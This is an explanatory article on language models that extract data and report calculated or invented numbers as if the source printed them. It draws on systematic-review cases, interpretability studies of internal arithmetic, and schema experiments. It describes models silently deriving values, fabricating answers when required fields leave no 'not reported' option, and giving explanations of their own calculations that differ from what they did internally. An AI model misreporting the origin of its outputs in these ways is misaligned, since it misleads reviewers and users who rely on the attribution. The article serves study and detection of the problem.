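# Undisclosed arithmetic: language models that report calculated numbers as if the source stated them

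## Stated numbers and calculated numbers

People often use language models, which are programs that read and write text, to extract data from documents. The user supplies a document and names the facts to find, many of them numbers, and the model returns them, often in a table. Sometimes the document doesn't state a number the user wants but does state others from which it can be calculated, such as a total and all but one of its parts. The model may then calculate the number and return it without saying so, and the reader assumes that the document states it. Even if the number is correct, the attribution is wrong, and when the number is correct nobody has a reason to go back and look for it in the document.

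### Women in a psoriasis trial

One example from medicine is small enough to check by hand. Researchers writing a systematic review, which gathers and combines the studies on a medical question, first copy data from each study into standard tables. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a slide talk from the Austrian branch of the review organisation Cochrane, showed the output of Anthropic's model Claude for one clinical trial. The output lists the trial's registration number, NCT02905006, and the number of female participants in three arms (groups that each receive one treatment): 17 (40.5%) on placebo, 19 (48.7%) on 64 mg of the antibody bimekizumab, and 11 (25.6%) on 160 mg. The registration number belongs to a trial in moderate-to-severe plaque psoriasis, which Papp, Merola and colleagues reported in *Dual neutralization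 of both interleukin 17A and interleukin 17F with bimekizumab* (2018).

Medical journals commonly report the make-up of a trial's arms this way, as a count followed by a percentage in brackets, and nothing on the slide indicates that the figures weren't copied from the article. The next slide shows a follow-up question asking Claude how it had calculated the female participants. Claude replied that the article's baseline table gave the total for each group and the percentage of men. It said it had subtracted the number of men from the total to get the number of women, then divided that by the total and multiplied by 100.

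A model's account of its own working is weak evidence of what it did, but its arithmetic is easy to redo. Each arm's size can be calculated from a count and its percentage. To one decimal place, 17 is 40.5% of only one whole number, 42. Likewise, 19 is 48.7% only of 39, and 11 is 25.6% only of 43. The trial's official results in the EU Clinical Trials Register, *A Multicenter, Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled, Parallel-Group, Dose Ranging Study* (2018), include the same three totals and the number of men.

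| Arm | Participants | Men | Participants minus men | Women as a share of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 42 | 25 | 17 | 40.48% |
| Bimekizumab 64 mg | 39 | 20 | 19 | 48.72% |
| Bimekizumab 160 mg | 43 | 32 | 11 | 25.58% |

All six of Claude's figures are right, including one that would have been easy to get wrong. Two arms of the trial received 160 mg, one of them after a larger first dose, and each had 11 women. The arm with the larger first dose had 40 people, so women made up 27.5% of it, and Claude's 25.6% is the figure for the other arm.

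Claude's explanation starts from the percentage of men and then subtracts the number of men, without saying how it got the number from the percentage. If the table printed only percentages, Claude would have had to calculate the number first (59.5% of 42 is 24.99, so 25 men). It could also have subtracted 59.5 from 100, which gives the same 40.5. The output looks the same whichever way Claude got the figure.

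The register prints the number of women in each arm, so anyone who extracts from it can copy the 17 that, by Claude's account, takes a subtraction to get from the journal article. Whether a number is stated or calculated therefore depends on which document is the source. A stated value is a number that the source prints, even in another format, such as "nineteen" for 19. A derived value is a number that the source does not print but that can be calculated from numbers it does print, which are called the operands. The register prints no percentages for women, so 40.5% is a derived value there too, with 17 and 42 as its operands. When a model presents a derived value with no sign that it calculated it, this is called an undisclosed derivation.

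### What the slides leave open

Gartlehner's slides don't show the prompt behind these lines or the version of Claude that wrote them, but some of this can be inferred. This part of the talk summarises *Data Extraction for Evidence Synthesis Using a Large Language Model* (2023), in which Gartlehner, Kahwati and colleagues gave Claude 2 ten trial reports, including the bimekizumab article, and prompted it for 16 items from each. Their prompt on sex asked specifically for the percentage of women. Their prompts also seem to have stayed close to the written definition of each item. In an example from Gartlehner's earlier talk under the same title, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (2024), the prompt repeats the definition "the last name of the first author" and adds an instruction about the capital letter. The definition for women calls for the count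 and percentage in each treatment group, to one decimal place, but doesn't specify how to get them.

So Claude probably received a plain request for women's numbers, though this is a guess. Later in the 2025 slides, Gartlehner recommends a different kind of prompt. It instructs the model to look for explicit information, to write "not reported" where there is none, and, in the next line, to calculate missing numbers or percentages from the available data if possible. If Claude had received that prompt, it would have had permission to subtract, and its only fault would have been not disclosing the calculation.

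The slide may also omit some of what Claude wrote, since it shows only three of the trial's six arms. Gartlehner and colleagues found that Claude 2 frequently quoted the text supporting an answer and gave its location in the article, though their prompts asked for neither. Claude may have added a similar note to the women's figures, and Gartlehner may have left it out of the slide.

Calculation is an accepted part of data extraction, which Gartlehner and colleagues describe as ranging from simple copying to transformations and calculations. They report that in some of the ten trials Claude calculated the number of women by subtracting the number of men from the total, and they remark that their human extractors would have had to do the same. They scored the item as correct in all ten trials. Their error classification covers major errors, minor errors, fabricated data and missed data. A correct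 derived value fits none of these classes, so it counts towards the accuracy figure in the same way as a copied number.

People do this too, and sometimes make mistakes. The researchers found some human errors when they compared their own table with Claude's. Among these, Gartlehner lists an entry for women on placebo that reads 23 (39.6), with 60.4 as the corrected percentage. The two percentages add up to 100, so the extractor had probably recorded the share of men.

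Claude 2 did sometimes disclose that an article lacked the requested number. When one article gave a median but the researchers had asked for a mean, Claude answered that the article did not report the mean and offered the median, minimum and maximum instead. Unlike "17 (40.5%)", that answer lets a reader know which numbers the article contains.

### Five grades of reported number

This section separates five degrees of distance between a reported number and its source. Suppose a model fills in a table and gives 40.5% as the percentage of women on placebo. Each row below describes a different source that the model could have based that number on.

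| Grade | What the source prints about the placebo arm | How the cell comes to read 40.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | Women: 40.5% | The model repeats the number |
| Reformatted or rounded | Women: 40.48% | The model drops a digit |
| Calculated from source numbers alone | 17 women among 42 participants | 17 ÷ 42 |
| Calculated with an added assumption | Men: 59.5% | 100 − 59.5, on the assumption that everyone else is a woman |
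| Fabricated | Nothing about sex | No number in the source leads there |

The finished table shows the same five characters in all five cases. Claude's real output also mixed copied and calculated numbers. The registration number at the top is copied, since it appears in Papp and colleagues' abstract, but Claude said it had calculated the figures directly below.

Copied and reformatted numbers are stated values. Rounding is a borderline case because it changes the digits, but it uses no second number from the source, so it is simplest to count rounded numbers as stated values too. Models can still round incorrectly. The one minor error that Gartlehner and colleagues recorded was a standard deviation (a measure of spread) that Claude gave as 13.9 instead of the correctly rounded 14.0.

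Both grades of calculation yield derived values, but they differ in whether the source supplies everything the calculation needs. Dividing 17 women by 42 participants requires nothing further once it is clear that the percentage is a share of the whole arm. Other results require an assumption about something the source does not print, and may depend almost entirely on that assumption, with hardly any arithmetic. One of the 16 items in the study was the number of participants whom the trial's researchers analysed. In many articles, though not all, Claude 2 correctly inferred this from the number who had entered the trial. That inference holds if the analysis left nobody out. In the bimekizumab trial, 42 people started on placebo and 37 completed the treatment period, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register, so an analysis of everyone and an analysis of those who finished would have different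 totals. The source contains the number 42 either way, but it may not state that 42 people were analysed.

A fabricated value is neither stated in the source nor obtainable from it. Claude 2 appears to have produced one from the same psoriasis article. When Gartlehner and colleagues asked for the result on the trial's main outcome, the model gave wrong data for two groups. One set belonged to a different dose group, and the other "appeared to be fabricated". The caution in "appeared" is justified, because showing that a number is fabricated means showing that no reasonable calculation on the source produces it, which is harder than showing that the number is absent from the page. Gartlehner also warns that a model may have memorised published data during its training. A memorised number that is neither stated in the supplied document nor obtainable from it is fabricated with respect to that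 document, even if it is true.

The grades do not measure accuracy. The numbers from the wrong dose group were stated values, but they were used in the wrong place. Claude's figures for women were derived values, and all of them were correct.

### Tokens, passes and fields

The way a language model produces text explains why the difference between the grades doesn't reach the reader. A model handles text in tokens, which are words, characters or pieces of words. A number such as 40.5 may take up more than one token. The model produces each token in a forward pass, which is one run through its layers of calculation, then adds the token to the text and runs again.

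Many models write a chain of thought, text in which they work through the task, before they answer. Some products show it to the user, and others hide it or show a summary. Users can also ask for it in the prompt. Gartlehner recommends telling the model to think step by step for harder conversions, such as getting a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an estimate) from a confidence interval (the range that a study prints around its result). The model must first decide whether the result is a difference in means or a ratio. If it is a ratio, the model must take natural logarithms of the result and of the interval before calculating the standard error. If the model writes out these steps, anyone can check them. A subtraction such as 42 − 25 is so small that a model may do it without writing anything down.

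Structured output is an answer in fixed fields, for example one for the number of women and another for the percentage, so that a program can load it straight into a spreadsheet or database. Unless the designer adds a field for it, there is no place to record where a value came from. The model may have written out its subtraction in a chain of thought, but that working isn't copied into the field with the result.

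### Where the problem arises

Evidence reviews are the best-documented setting, and reviewers now have current models fill in long forms. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each fill in 48 fields per study for eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children, a total of 384 values per model. The fields ranged from study design to outcomes. Such a form has the same fields for every article, but articles differ in what they report. If an article gives the number of men but not the number of women, and the form has a field for women, a model could calculate the number.

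Financial analysis has the same mismatch between forms and documents. An analyst's spreadsheet may have a column for profit margin, while a company's filing gives only revenue and profit, so the margin has to be calculated. In the spreadsheet, the result looks like a figure the company published, although the company may use a different definition of profit to calculate its margin.

Suppose a chemistry paper reports that a compound melts between 118 and 122 °C, and a scientific database has a single field for the melting point. A model that enters 120 has taken the midpoint and assumed that it can stand for the range. Someone who later downloads ten thousand such entries will see 120 presented as a measured value, with a citation to the paper.

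Summaries name their sources in sentences rather than in fields. If a report gives sales of 40 million one year and 50 million the next, a model may write that, according to the report, sales rose by 25%. The percentage is correct, but the model calculated it and the report does not state it.

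## How a model calculates without written working

Claude could report 17 women on placebo without printing a subtraction because a language model does many calculations to produce a single token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which every token of the text has a state, which is a long list of numbers that each layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using those probabilities. The vocabulary contains all the digits, and in some models a token for every whole number up to 999, so a model asked for a number from a text can output any number, whether or not the text contains it.

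Each layer has two parts. Attention lets each token's state take in information from the states of earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's state separately.

### Copying a number and making a new one

Suppose a trial report contains "Women: 17" and the model has to fill in a field for the number of women. At the last token before the answer, attention can copy the 17 from after the matching label into the model's internal state at that position. Later layers only have to preserve it for 17 to be the most probable next token.

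If the report gives 42 participants and 25 men instead, attention has to move both numbers to that last token, along with information that the task is a subtraction. The MLPs in later layers then have to turn this combined information into a state that makes 17 probable, although 17 was not part of what attention moved.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, observed this division of labour in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers. They gave it prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =" and, after each attention step and each MLP, converted the last token's state into the word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. The operands appeared only after attention steps. The first operand was the top candidate at some layer in 49% of the larger sums, and the second in 45%. The plus sign appeared at layer 37 in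 nearly all of them. The correct result appeared around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply in the last layer. For sums below 100, it appeared as early as layer 26.

The method found only one of the two operands in 64% of cases, so it misses something, because the model needs both to add them. Baeumel and colleagues suppose that the other operand reaches the last token in a form that their method can't decode.

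### Mental arithmetic at the last token

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its answers accurate. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, and with sums of three whole numbers from 0 to 100. The intact model answers 99.4% of these correctly in a single token.

The researchers first prevented the numbers' tokens from sharing information in the early layers. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with that token's average state across many other sums of the same form. The state for 42 still reflected that 42 is a number in an addition, but held no information about the other two numbers. Accuracy barely fell, but it collapsed when they extended this to a sixteenth layer. Next they blocked attention everywhere except at the last token, and let the last token attend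 to the others in only two layers. In the remaining 15 layers, it had no access to the other tokens. The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the intact model got right.

This model adds in three stages. Through almost half of its layers, the numbers do not need to exchange information. Two layers then collect them at the last token, and the later layers calculate the sum. The collecting needs few of the two layers' 64 attention heads, units that each direct attention in their own way. Accuracy was still 95.5% after the researchers removed 59 of them. Three of the important heads each attend mainly to one operand. In the intact model, the correct answer starts to appear among the top candidates at about layer 24.

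The model shows no sign of keeping a running total. A person adding 42, 20 and 15 will usually get to 62 first. The model could have done the same by adding the first two numbers at the second number's token and passing the result along, but the stripped-down version does just as well even though its earlier tokens never exchange information. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) found something similar in two-step problems, where the answer depends on a sub-answer that the model doesn't write. Merin replaced the model's states at the five tokens between the sub-answer's equation and the answer with states from another problem. If the model had been carrying the sub-answer forward on its own, the final answer should have changed to match, but it did so in only 0.2–0.3% of cases. Replacing the state at an operand's own token changed the answer in 88–90% of cases.

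Counting may work differently. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that three of six open models build up a count as they read the items in a list, then pass it to the last token. The interventions that showed this had no effect in the other three. A model asked how many sites took part in a trial might therefore have most of the count ready by the end of the list, whereas it would compute a sum of three printed figures only when the form requires it.

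The stripped-down Llama handled "The sum of 3 and 4 is" perfectly, but when the same additions were presented as a story about two children's cookies, it solved only 0.5% of those that the intact model could solve. Extracting numbers from a report is more like solving the cookie problem than completing the bare sum. The intact model must use something more than the two-layer collection for such problems, but Mamidanna and colleagues did not identify it.

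A model seems to calculate in the same way whether a sum is bare or embedded in text. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models, and found a compact set of MLP neurons that contributes to the answer in all three formats. Where a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied these neurons' activity from the success into the failure. This repaired more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The repair is weaker evidence than it sounds, because activity that late in the model may already contain the answer. The overlap between formats is better evidence, and it suggests that a model handles a subtraction in a table or a paragraph with the same mechanism as "42 − 25 =".

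### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's internal activity into features and mapped which features influence which others. Each feature is a pattern that responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They found two paths that operate in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. One operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table links that pair to a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

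The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the usual school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The tracing for that prompt showed the same two paths as before. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to describe addition from people's written descriptions, but learns to add by a separate process that doesn't let it observe how it adds. Claude's account of how it found the number of women in the psoriasis trial could likewise describe the textbook method rather than the one it used.

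The same addition-table feature was also active in texts that contain no plus sign or request to add. One was a table of astronomical observations. An observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. A reader who saw the year in that reference would assume the model had remembered or copied it. The researchers left open how the model recognises that a text calls for addition and which numbers to add.

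They also looked at a calculation with an intermediate result, (4 + 5) × 3. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9. When the context shows that a multiplication is still to come, these features also feed the 9 into that multiplication, and the model writes 27. The 9 never appears in the text. Working out the percentage of women from the number of men would need a similar chain, with the 17 as the intermediate result.

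### Heuristics and waves

Researchers disagree about what the calculating layers do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that the models they studied add numbers using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure. Each neuron involved responds to a simple condition, such as the result lying in a certain range, the result leaving a certain remainder on division, or the two operands being equal. Each neuron raises the probability of the numbers that fit its condition, and the model outputs the number that fits the most conditions.

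On the rival account, models represent numbers as waves. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found components that repeat at regular intervals as numbers increase. A component that repeats every ten numbers records only the last digit, like a clock face with ten positions, 36 degrees apart. To find the last digit of 36 + 59, the model adds the angles for 6 (216 degrees) and 9 (324 degrees). The total is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, so no carrying is needed. Components that repeat over much longer intervals give the approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the combined shape as a helix, a spiral that rises as numbers increase, and showed how a model builds the helix for a sum from the helices of the two numbers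 being added.

The two accounts may describe the same thing at different levels, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 could get its signal from a ten-position clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) has elements of both. It isolates 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that write to particular waves, and shows the model using them for hours, days and months as well as for plain numbers. To find the month five months after October, the model would first add 10 and 5 to get 15, and then convert 15 to March. What a model learns also depends on how it splits numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the waves appear reliably when a number takes several tokens, but only in some training runs when it takes one.

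Models' mistakes also show that size and digits come from separate components. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) had five small open models multiply without written working, on 16,991 problems ranging from single digits to three digits by four. The models got between 25% and 61% right. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it isn't general. Still, a wrong product can be about the right size and look reasonable in a table.

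Someone with access to a model's internals could in principle check whether a number was copied or calculated, but this is difficult even in a laboratory. The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to read a value out of the model's internal states. Merin showed that a digit copied from the question is present at the last token, but that a standard probe identifies it at most 52% of the time, even after training on 45,000 questions. Irrelevant words in the question also leave traces there. A probe that seems to find a calculated value may therefore be reading the numbers it was calculated from, and a probe's failure to find a value is only weak evidence that the value is absent.

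### Which operations work

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested the limits of this unwritten arithmetic. They gave 500 problems in each of nine tasks to eight leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.1. They ran some models with as much reasoning text as the settings allowed, some with little or none, and some both ways. In every prompt, they instructed the model to give only the answer, in a fixed format, and not to use a calculator.

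The numbers were far harder to calculate with than those in most documents, with up to 15 significant digits and sizes from a hundred-trillionth to nearly a thousand trillion. Because exact answers are hard to get with such numbers, Kreitner and colleagues also used a score that gives credit for being close. It divides the difference between the answer and the true value by the sum of their sizes, then converts the result to a logarithmic scale on which 100 means agreement to 15 digits. An answer that is right to three digits scores about 20. If the true value is 40.0 and the model answers 40.4, it scores 15.

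| Task | Score, little or no reasoning | Exactly right, little or no reasoning | Exactly right, maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest number in a list | not used | 95.8–100% | 99.2–100% |
| Addition and subtraction | 79.1–99.6 | 50.0–82.2% | 84.0–98.4% |
| Mean of two to five numbers | 58.2–81.9 | 33.2–55.8% | 63.4–73.8% |
| Division | 29.5–51.3 | 6.6–21.8% | 31.6–91.4% |
| Multiplication | 30.9–44.5 | 13.6–23.2% | 27.8–97.8% |
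| Powers and roots | 19.0–25.5 | 2.2–3.4% | 5.6–46.8% |
| Standard deviation | 11.8–16.5 | 2.2–4.4% | 7.0–34.4% |

Each range runs from the weakest model to the strongest. The top row is a copying task: the answer is always one of the numbers in the prompt, so the models hardly need to reason. Every row below it requires a number that isn't in the prompt. Kreitner and colleagues describe the results without reasoning as excellent for both addition and means, which is fair for addition but generous for means. The best score for means, 81.9, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can't switch its reasoning off completely and wrote 111 tokens per problem. No other model in the no-reasoning group scored above 67.6 for means.

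The wave account may explain this order. Kreitner and colleagues prove that if numbers are stored as sets of waves, each wave of a sum can be calculated from the matching waves of the numbers being added. Multiplication has no such shortcut, so a network has to recover the digits, multiply them, handle the carries and convert the result back. Their proof concerns number encodings that people designed, and the waves that models learn are messier. A mean adds a further difficulty because the model has to sum the list and then divide by its length.

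Most models write a number in pieces, which also helps. Kreitner and colleagues trained small models from scratch only on calculating means. Those that wrote their answers in single digits or groups of digits scored 96.5 and 97.6, respectively. A model that used the researchers' own encoding, which represents a whole number as one token, scored 53.4. They attribute the gap to the extra forward passes, which let a model refine its answer digit by digit. A model may therefore do several rounds of calculation while it writes a mean such as 40.5, even though the only text it produces is the number.

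Poor exact scores on 15-digit numbers are weak evidence about whether a model can average three ages. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got 33.2% of means exactly right, and its average score was 58.2. If the exact answers scored 100, the others must have averaged about 37, which corresponds to five or six correct digits. By the same estimate, its wrong quotients averaged between three and four correct digits, and its wrong standard deviations about two. Some answers will have been much further out than these averages, but documents rarely print more than four digits, and a percentage such as 40.5 needs only three.

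Even a modest model does well with small whole numbers. Mamidanna and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B got 96.2% of additions, 89.9% of subtractions, 93.7% of multiplications and 96.6% of divisions right with numbers up to 100, though they included only divisions with a whole-number answer. When they asked for "the difference of" the two numbers instead of using a minus sign, the model got every subtraction right.

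When a model extracts numbers from a source, totals and remainders are the easiest for it to calculate without written working, followed by averages of a few values. It can probably calculate most simple percentages this way too. It is much less likely to get a standard deviation right, so if it reports a correct one that the source doesn't state, it probably used written working or a calculator.

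### How much fits without a chain of thought

Models have improved considerably since the generation that Kreitner and colleagues tested. One measure of what a model can do without reasoning in text (a chain of thought, or CoT) is its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough, with outer limits of eight minutes and an hour, because the model solves nearly everything in the test set. The UK's AI Security Institute arrived at about 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The model's largest gains were on tasks with several dependent steps, such as following a chain of look-ups.

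A person can find two numbers in a baseline table and subtract one from the other in less than a minute. Even if GPT-6 Astra's time horizon were half the estimate's lower limit, the model would have room for several such steps in a row without writing any of them down. But a time horizon at 50% success doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular table, and the test set covers many tasks besides arithmetic.

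Text that contains no working can also help a model calculate. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of fairly easy competition mathematics problems right when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when a meaningless string of counting numbers was inserted before the answer. The filler gives the model more tokens at which to calculate. Models released before 2024 showed no such benefit. When a model fills in a long form, the field names and values it has already written might serve the same purpose, though nobody seems to have tested this.

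### Working that exists but stays hidden

A model can also write its working where the reader can't see it. In tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 generated an average of 20 tokens to find a mean at its minimal reasoning setting, little more than the answer itself, and 3,613 at its maximal setting. The requested output was the same single line at both settings, so the answers look alike to a reader whether or not the model wrote out its working.

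If the model calculated in a hidden chain of thought, the steps exist as text, and the developer, or a user whose product displays the reasoning, may be able to find the subtraction and its operands there. If it calculated only within its forward passes, there is no such text to recover, and a later explanation is newly written. Companies that run closed models can also let them use a calculator without users seeing it. Kreitner and colleagues prohibited calculator use in their prompts and saw no sign of it in the reasoning, but they say they can't rule it out.

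Hidden working also lets a model calculate a wider range of numbers reliably. Between its minimal and maximal reasoning settings, GPT-5's share of exactly right answers rose from 6.6% to 91.4% on division and from 3.8% to 34.4% on standard deviations. A user who turns on reasoning to make an extraction more accurate therefore also gets a model that can fill more of a document's gaps with plausible numbers.

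## Why a model asked to extract calculates instead, and does not say so

A model may be able to subtract 25 from 42 without writing anything down, but that doesn't explain why it does so when asked to find a number. At least six causes are plausible. A direct test would keep the documents the same, change the prompt or the form, and count the calculated numbers in the output. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. A few similar experiments count values that models made up or copied from the wrong place. For calculated numbers, the evidence is mostly indirect, and some of the causes are conjecture.

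### The document gives a different number

A form often asks for one number when the document gives others. It may have one field for age when the article gives an average for each arm. The model can leave the field empty, copy a number that belongs to something else, or calculate, as Claude did with the number of women in the psoriasis trial.

Models don't always calculate. In *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models*, Yun, Pogrebitskiy and colleagues (2024) tested several models on 120 trial reports. In one trial, 40 cancer patients received chemotherapy with or without the drug amifostine. Severe mouth inflammation occurred in 25% of the patients without the drug and in none of those with it. The form had fields for the size of each group and the number of patients affected. Two of the researchers had prepared the reference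 answer by hand, which was 5 of 20 without amifostine and 0 of 20 with it. They got 20 by halving 40, and 5 is 25% of 20. GPT-4 entered "x", the code for unknown, for both group sizes, and entered the percentage, 25, as the number of patients affected.

The 25 is wrong, but the "x" is defensible because random assignment doesn't guarantee equal groups. For example, the three psoriasis arms in Claude's output had 42, 39 and 43 people. Yun and colleagues report that errors commonly came from failing to divide or subtract to get a group size. For outcomes measured on a scale, GPT-4 answered "unknown" 142 times where the reference had a number, and gave a number only 38 times where the reference had none. Not all of those 142 gaps called for arithmetic, but this early 2024 model often left a field empty when it could have filled it.

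Other models fill gaps more readily, especially when an item calls for judgement. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (Schroeder, Jaldi and colleagues, 2025) had three models extract 24 items from each of 112 studies. Papers usually state nine of these items outright, such as how long a study lasted. For the other 15, the reader has to sort the study into a category. Where the human coder had recorded "not reported", Gemini 1.5 Pro still gave an answer for 29% of the stated items and 81% of the category items. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the shares were 12% and 68%. Choosing a category isn't arithmetic, however, and human coders can also be wrong about what a paper leaves out.

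*Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025) describes similar behavior in chemistry. Models extracting the steps for making zeolites, a class of porous minerals, often included implicit information that the human annotators had deliberately left out.

The evidence for this cause is therefore indirect. There are clear individual cases, but nobody has measured how often a missing number leads a model to calculate one.

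### Two instructions for the same cell

The prompt may also invite calculation. The one that Gartlehner recommends has four steps for each item:

- (a) search the document for explicit information
- (b) if there is some, record it accurately
- (c) if there is none, record the item as "not reported"
- (d) if possible, calculate any missing numbers or percentages from the available data

Suppose the article reports that 42 participants received placebo and 59.5% of them were men, and the model has to extract the number of women. The article doesn't give that number, so under step (c) the answer is "not reported". But step (d) also applies, because the missing number can be calculated from the available data, and under that step the answer is 17. The prompt doesn't specify which step takes priority.

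A model could stop at "not reported", replace it with 17, or write something like "not reported; 17 by calculation". Only the last answer shows the reader that the model calculated a number the article didn't report, and the prompt includes no instruction to answer that way. Gartlehner's definition of the item makes such an answer less likely, because it requires a count and a percentage to one decimal place, and "17 (40.5%)" fits that format exactly. The definition also makes a calculation necessary whenever an article gives only the count or only the percentage.

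If the model takes the steps in order, (d) comes last and its result replaces "not reported". The only limit is "if possible", which allows any calculation the model can do, such as halving 40 patients to get 20 per group. The same prompt will therefore produce more calculated numbers as models get better at arithmetic.

Gartlehner's prompt for standard errors avoids the conflict. It instructs the model to calculate the standard error from the confidence interval if the publication doesn't report it, so the calculation clearly replaces "not reported". However, the prompt doesn't ask the model to label the result as calculated.

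*DocPilot* (2026), a system for answering questions about long documents, has a stricter rule. Its prompt instructs the model to use explicitly reported values and not to reconstruct others "unless the target value is absent and the evidence explicitly defines the derivation". This gives using reported values priority over calculating new ones. The rule would probably prevent the model from calculating 20 patients per group, since the excerpt from the amifostine report doesn't define a group as half of the patients. The model must also return its code and inputs with the answer, which show how it calculated the number.

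An instruction to calculate presumably makes models calculate more. How they resolve the conflict between steps (c) and (d) is conjecture, because nobody seems to have compared the results of Gartlehner's prompt with and without step (d).

### Fields that must contain something

Some forms leave a model no way to answer "not reported". Developers define a form's fields in a schema and can mark a field as required. Experiments have measured how this affects models' answers, though not for calculated numbers.

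Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models questions that the supplied text couldn't answer. One question asked what people thought of a social media post, but the text showed that the post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies without giving the wording of any reply. Usman kept the text and question the same and changed only the answer format. The table shows how often the models made up an answer.

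| Model | Prose | Fields with an "insufficient evidence" option | Required fields without that option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The result is clearest for GPT-5.5, which almost always acknowledged the missing replies in prose and always did when the form had an option for it, but made up an answer every time the form had no such option. Opus and Haiku have low figures in the last column because they often broke the format. Haiku ignored the form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill it in honestly, and Opus did not comply in 39 of 53. A program that expects a filled form treats such an answer as a failure, so a developer might well switch to a model that always fills the fields.

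A second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to pick the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it did so in all 20 trials. From a ticket with high priority and three earlier contacts, for example, it concluded that the customer was "frustrated". The form also required a quotation from the customer. GPT-5.5 never made one up, and instead wrote in the text field that no quote was available. Fixed lists and number-only fields have no room for such a disclaimer.

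Usman counts "frustrated" as fabricated, but it resembles a derived value because the model seems to have inferred it from facts on the ticket and a large assumption. It is the experiment's closest parallel to calculating a number to fill a field.

An instruction in the prompt may not prevent this. When Usman told models not to infer people's mood, made-up answers in prose fell from 39% to 4%. When models had to fill in required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six tested, though each model had only ten trials. Adding "do not calculate" to an extraction prompt might have as little effect if the form still requires a number.

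Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, studied a related pressure using 558 real documents. They asked eight open-weight models to list items such as the requests in an email, and the schema sometimes set a minimum number of entries. One email contained a single request, but the schema asked for at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email that was not a request, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

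When a document had fewer items than the schema's minimum, 55.4% of lists had too many entries, compared with 34.5% when the schema had no minimum. The minimum made no difference when the document already had enough items. Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, so models under this kind of pressure tend to use material from the document before they make anything up. With numbers, that could mean copying one from the wrong row or calculating one from the right rows.

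Common fixes helped only partly. When the software forced the model to meet the minimum, 90.1% of the lists had too many entries, and allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced this only to 51.0%. Telling the model that fewer items were fine removed the effect on average, but the models then missed more of the real items. Some extraction programs send the model an error message and ask again when its output doesn't fit the schema. These retries raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 10.0% to 69.0%. A program that rejects an empty number field and asks again might similarly push a model to calculate.

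Developers sometimes tell models to fill gaps. The prompt for *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, sets defaults for required fields whose information is missing. A text field gets a # character, which a reader can recognise as a placeholder. A field with a fixed list of options gets the first option unless the schema sets another default, and that looks like a real answer. The model may leave a field null (empty) only if the schema explicitly allows it.

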